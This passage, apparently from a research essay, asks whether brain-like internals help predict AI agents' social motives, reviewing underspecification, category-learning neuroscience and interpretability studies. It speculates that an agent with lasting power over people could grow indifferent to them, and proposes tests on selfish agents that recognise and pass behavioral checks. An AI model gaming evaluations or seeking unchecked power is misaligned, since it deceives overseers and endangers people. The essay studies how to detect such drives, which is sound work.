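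The copies diverged less when the researchers brightened the photographs instead, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. In another experiment, they trained ten classifiers to detect eye disease in images from several types of camera. Two of them gave nearly identical risk estimates for images from those cameras, but clearly different ones for images from a type of camera not used in training.

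D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favors the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so training would push every copy of the classifier to use them. A developer can't solve that kind of problem by choosing the most brain-like of fifty copies, because all fifty have probably learned the same rule.

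More recent networks have the same weakness. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples. In the two setups that generalized best, most of the five runs did well on three new sets of shapes, but one or two did much worse on all three.

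There is also evidence that such differences in behavior correspond to differences inside the networks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues examined the loss landscape for the same 100 copies of BERT. A loss landscape gives a network's error for every possible setting of its weights. The copies that relied on the shortcut were in a different low-error region from the copies that generalized better. Dividing the copies by region gave almost the same two groups as dividing them by their answers to the trick sentences.

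That is encouraging for anyone who wants to examine an agent's internals, but it helps less with brain data. A researcher would still have to test at least one copy from each region on the trick sentences to find out which region was the good one. And a human brain has no position in a network's loss landscape, so researchers can't use it to tell which region is more human.

### Brain data and two theories of categories

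Researchers have used brain data to settle at least one question that could not be settled from people's choices alone, though it was about categories, not motives. According to exemplar theory, people decide whether something is a bird by comparing it with the individual birds they remember, while according to prototype theory, they compare it with a single typical bird. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, partly because the two theories often predict the same answers.

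The theories can predict the same choice but different internal processes, as a small invented example shows. Each object has four features, written as 1 or 0, and each feature on which two objects differ halves their similarity. A person has learned that 1110, 1101 and 1011 belong to category A, and that 0001, 0010 and 0100 belong to category B. The prototypes are 1111 and 0000. For each theory, we add up a new object's similarity to everything the person would have stored.

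| | Choice under both theories | Total similarity to stored examples | Total similarity to prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | A | 1.88 | 1.06 |
| 1110 | A | 2.06 | 0.63 |

Both theories predict that the person will put both objects in category A. But exemplar theory predicts a stronger internal match for the familiar object, 1110, while prototype theory predicts a stronger match for the typical one, 1111.

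In *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, Mack, Preston and Love (2013) looked for this quantity in the brain. Their 20 subjects learned to sort nine objects into two categories, then sorted the same nine and seven new ones in a scanner without feedback. The researchers fitted both theories to each subject's choices during learning. Both predicted the choices in the scanner about equally well, and only one subject's choices clearly favored either theory.

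Next, the researchers used patterns of brain activity to predict each theory's internal match. The predictions correlated at 0.67 with the match for exemplar theory and at 0.46 with the match for prototype theory. Brain activity fitted exemplar theory better in thirteen subjects, prototype theory better in one, and both equally well in six. The researchers had also tested their method on simulated brain activity generated from one theory or the other. It identified the right theory in both cases, even though only 5 percent of the simulated locations carried any signal.

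Unlike the whole-pattern scores in the previous section, this experiment started with two rival models, each specifying a quantity to look for, and a measure that the researchers had already shown could tell the two apart. A researcher with two candidate specifications for a social drive could follow the same plan.

But Mack and colleagues did not show that exemplar theory, which matched brain activity more closely, also better predicted what people would do next. Seven of the 16 objects in the scanner were new, and on the full set the two theories still predicted choices about equally well. To interest a developer, the researchers would have needed to find objects for which the theories made different predictions, then check whether the 13 subjects whose brain activity fit exemplar theory sorted those objects as it predicts.

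Later studies also disagree about whether prototype or exemplar theory better fits brain activity. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, describe an earlier experiment in which prototype theory better fitted both brain activity and choices. In their own experiment, 29 people learned to tell two species of cartoon animal apart. Tests during learning found prototype and exemplar signals in different brain regions, but only the prototype signals remained by the final test.

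These results don't necessarily contradict those of Mack and colleagues, because people may be able to form either kind of representation, to different degrees in different tasks. Bowman and colleagues deliberately used training examples that were close to the prototypes, because earlier work suggested that this encourages people to form a prototype. A researcher who finds the signature of a motive in one economic game should therefore be cautious about assuming that it would appear in another game.

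The locations of the signals are also inconsistent. Bowman and colleagues found prototype signals in the front of the hippocampus and exemplar signals in the lateral parietal cortex. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (Blank and Bayer, 2022) used dot patterns and a single category, and its analysis of activity patterns found nearly the reverse, with exemplar signals in the hippocampus and prototype signals in parietal areas. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of autistic adolescents, also found prototype signals in parietal areas and in the lateral occipital cortex, where Mack and colleagues had found exemplar signals. Unless differences between the tasks explain these inconsistencies, a researcher can't use the active region to decide which theory an agent should follow.

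Better behavioral tests also helped here. In the final test of the cartoon-animal experiment, 66 percent of subjects made choices that clearly fitted prototype theory better than exemplar theory. The choices made during learning also contained a clue to the exemplar signals. Subjects were right about 83 percent of the animals they had studied and 77 percent of new animals that were equally typical, a difference that prototype theory doesn't predict.

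### Robust vision without a closer match

Research on vision is more relevant to the developer's question, because it compares many trained networks and tests which of them respond as people do. Networks are sensitive to adversarial examples, such as an altered image of a panda that some misclassify as a gibbon. Training a network on such images can make it more robust. It then generalizes more as people do, at least in this respect, so one might expect its internal activity to become more like a brain's.

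*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested this with nine robust networks. Their activity was no more similar to recordings from two visual regions in macaques than that of ordinary networks. It had become much less similar to the activity of ordinary networks, so the training had changed how the robust networks represented images without making those representations more like the brain's. Ranking the networks by their neural scores would therefore have given a researcher no reason to prefer the robust ones.

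Training a network to resemble the brain may be more useful than measuring the resemblance afterward. Dapello, Kar and colleagues reported that bringing a network's representations closer to those in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, improved both its robustness and its match with human behavior. The two findings are compatible, because brain-like networks might usually be robust even if most robust networks aren't brain-like, as multiple realizability would suggest. Almost any additional constraint might make a network more robust, so confirming that the resemblance to the brain was responsible would require comparing these networks with others trained the same way on scrambled recordings.

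The connection between performance and neural similarity also seems to have weakened over time. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) argues that networks have become worse models of the inferotemporal cortex as they have improved at their tasks. This is good evidence that high performance doesn't guarantee a brain-like network. It is weaker evidence about human-like generalization, because a network can become more accurate without making the same choices as people in unfamiliar cases.

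How much of this applies to social drives depends on what the developer is trying to match. Vision and category learning depend largely on the Learning Subsystem, so results from them may carry over to how an agent represents partners, promises or unfair offers, but they are poor evidence about its drives. Vision tasks also usually have a correct answer, unlike decisions about how much money to give a stranger, so networks under pressure to be accurate will converge on many of the same responses to them.

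The category experiments are a better guide to method, because they compared specific rivals on a specific variable. But the experimenters invented both categories, so everything relevant that the subjects knew about them came from a few hours of designed training. People who play an economic game bring a lifetime of social experience to it, and if Byrnes is right, that experience affects what they want as well as what they know.

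### How one circuit can produce two motives

According to Byrnes, the compassion / spite circuit makes people crave admiration if it is active mostly when others are thinking about them, and makes them compassionate if it is active mostly at other times. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to seeing someone out of the corner of her eye or hearing a distant voice, but reliably reacts to eye contact. He expects her desire for admiration to be strong relative to her compassion. He suggests that many autistic people have roughly the opposite pattern. They may readily notice people in the background but avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them, which would leave them with fairly typical compassion and an unusually weak desire for admiration.

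We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Two agents have identical circuits, and both get the same reward from a friend's pleasure when the circuit is active. When a friend is pleased, the circuit of an agent like Phoebe is active 90 percent of the time if the friend is thinking of the agent and 10 percent of the time if the friend is thinking of something else. For the other agent, these figures are reversed. Each agent can give a friend a large present, which brings the friend 4 units of pleasure, or a small one, which brings 1. If a present carries the giver's name, the friend thinks of the giver.

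| Average reward | Agent like Phoebe | Agent with the opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large present with the agent's name on it | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Small present with the agent's name on it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Large anonymous present | 0.4 | 3.6 |

When every present has the giver's name on it, both agents prefer to give the large one. A developer who tested only this case would conclude that they are equally generous. But when they must choose between a small present with the giver's name on it and a large anonymous one, the agent like Phoebe gives the small present and the other agent gives the large one.

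Comparing the agents' circuits with the human one wouldn't reveal this. The agents' circuits have identical code and, when active, give the same reward for each unit of pleasure. The agents differ in when the circuit becomes active and in what they have learned from it. The developer could predict which present an agent will choose by looking at the value it has learned to place on a friend's pleasure when the friend doesn't know whom to thank, but a simple behavioral test with anonymous presents would work just as well.

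An agent could end up like Phoebe without anyone intending it. If it only ever met people who were speaking to it, its circuit would be active almost entirely when someone was attending to it, and on Byrnes's account the agent should learn to seek approval. Even a developer who had copied the human circuit perfectly would need to give the agent plenty of experience of people who are busy with something else.

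The circuit's response also depends on how much seems to be at stake. In Byrnes's example, people react more strongly to their boss's feelings than to a neighbor's, even if they like both. If an agent gained lasting power over everyone else, so that their reactions no longer affected its prospects, its arousal when it met people might fall, and the reward for their happiness would shrink with it. This is speculative, as is the theory behind it, but if it is right, an agent could match people closely in both its behavior and its circuit and still become indifferent to them once it no longer needed anything from them.

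### A blinded test

Reasoning about invented agents can't show how often internal data improves predictions in practice. To find out, a developer could train many agents with known reward functions, then ask people who don't know those functions to predict what the agents will do.

Half of the agents would receive a reward for mutual cooperation or a penalty for unfairness, and the other half would care only about their own payoff. The developer would keep only agents that behave alike in a long series of repeated games, and would match the two halves on agent size, design and training environment. Otherwise, the evaluators might learn that larger agents tend to be selfish, and use size to identify selfish agents without understanding their drives.

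The evaluators would then predict each agent's choices in held-out situations, such as one in which the agent gains permanent control over its partners' payoffs. One group would see only the agent's past choices. A second group would also see the agent's internal activity, but not its reward code or a labeled reward signal, because a brain scan provides neither. A third group would see the past choices and internal activity from a different agent. If the third group did as well as the second, any improvement over the first must have come from something other than the information in the signals, such as greater effort.

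A fair comparison also needs a group of evaluators who can spend the budget for internal data on more behavioral tests instead. They could run any games except the held-out ones. Announcing the last round of a game would expose most of the selfish agents, and internal data would then add little. The experiment would therefore be most informative with agents that recognize such tests and pass them.

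Asking evaluators to predict an agent's choices has a practical advantage over asking them to name its drive. An agent can fail to learn the reward it was trained on, so its reward code may mislabel its drive. The developer wants to know what the agent will choose in the held-out situation, and anyone can check that choice.

The evaluators should give probabilities, which the developer can score by the squared difference from the outcome, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. If half of the agents cooperate and the evaluators can't tell which, the best they can do is answer 0.5 every time, for an average error of 0.25. Suppose internal data lets them identify an agent's choice with the 68.4 percent accuracy that Hein and her colleagues achieved with human motives. If they state that confidence honestly, their average error falls to

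0.684 × 0.316² + 0.316 × 0.684² = 0.216

This is a modest gain, and the developer would need about 56 independently trained agents to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that accuracy from guessing.

Even a large gain would show only that an agent's own signals are informative. To test neural-level matching, the developer would also have to scan people in the repeated games and record what they do in the held-out situations. The developer would then rank the agents by their similarity to the scans and check whether the higher-ranked agents chose more like the people did in the held-out situations. This part of the experiment would have to use milder situations, such as dictator games, instead of permanent power over others.

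If the evaluators can't predict an agent's choices even with full access to its activity, comparing that activity with a noisy brain scan is unlikely to help. Starting with the agents therefore makes sense, and it also costs much less.

### Predicting a rule from familiar examples

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran something close to the part of this experiment that needs no human data. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string fitted either both of two rules or neither. The counting rule accepts a string with as many closing as opening parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to come after the opening one it matches. For example, `(())` fits both rules and `(()))` fits neither. The researchers kept strings that fit only the counting rule, such as `)(`,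 for the final test.

All 270 networks classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, most clearly followed one rule or the other, with few in between. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These networks couldn't have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings that fit neither rule. The researchers suspect the shortcut was left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only where it caused mistakes. An agent might similarly have an old habit that never appears in tests but returns in an unfamiliar situation.

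The researchers then looked inside the networks, using only familiar strings. These networks have attention heads, which determine how much each earlier symbol contributes to the answer. Some heads consistently distinguished the points in a string where the nesting rule was broken from those where it wasn't. Networks with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. This held separately for networks with two and three layers, and knowing whether a network had such a head helped predict its behavior beyond what its design and training settings already showed.

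Li and colleagues found a similar connection in 79 language models that had learned to turn statements into questions. The training sentences didn't show whether the model should move the first auxiliary verb to the front or the one in the main clause. Models with an attention head that concentrated on the main clause's verb tended to move the main clause's auxiliary in new sentences.

This is good evidence that internal signals can predict how networks with equal test results will differ in behavior. But the parts that predicted which rule a network would follow did not always help it follow that rule. When the researchers made all the heads spread their attention evenly, some networks became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected, but networks with the more common type of head became better. In the models that formed questions, a similar change made almost no difference.

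A brain signal could therefore help predict a motive without being part of the mechanism that produces it, but the prediction could easily fail under different conditions. Li and colleagues could rely on this kind of predictor because they had hundreds of similarly trained networks and could see how each had turned out. A developer has no comparable reason to expect a side effect of a human drive to appear in an agent with a different design and history.

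Experiments on larger language models suggest that internal signals with a causal role in behavior are better at predicting it in new situations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. The researchers knew from earlier work which internal variables the model used when it answered correctly. They gave it an unfamiliar version of the question, for example with prices in lira instead of dollars, and copied the values of those variables into its processing of familiar questions. If the model then gave the same answer it had given to the unfamiliar question, it was probably still using the same method, and that answer was probably right.

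On familiar questions, this worked about as well as the model's own confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar ones, methods based on causal variables did significantly better than the alternatives, and the best one raised average AUROC by about 14 percent over earlier methods. This pattern supports the case for internal evidence, which helped most where behavior on familiar examples was the poorest guide.

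However, the method requires the model to process the new question first. The method is useful when nobody knows the right answer, but less useful to a developer who wants to know in advance whether an agent will cooperate, because the agent is about to act by the time it has processed the situation. The developer could still use the signals to stop the agent if the action can wait for the check.

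Li and colleagues made their predictions from familiar data alone, which is closer to what the developer needs. But they knew both candidate rules and looked for attention patterns that fit one of them, so their study wasn't blinded as described above. They also warn that similar analyses may be difficult in larger models, where single attention heads matter less, and outside artificial tasks, where nobody knows the possible rules in advance. For human social drives, researchers would have to use the list of candidate specifications in place of those rules, and the list may not include the right specification.
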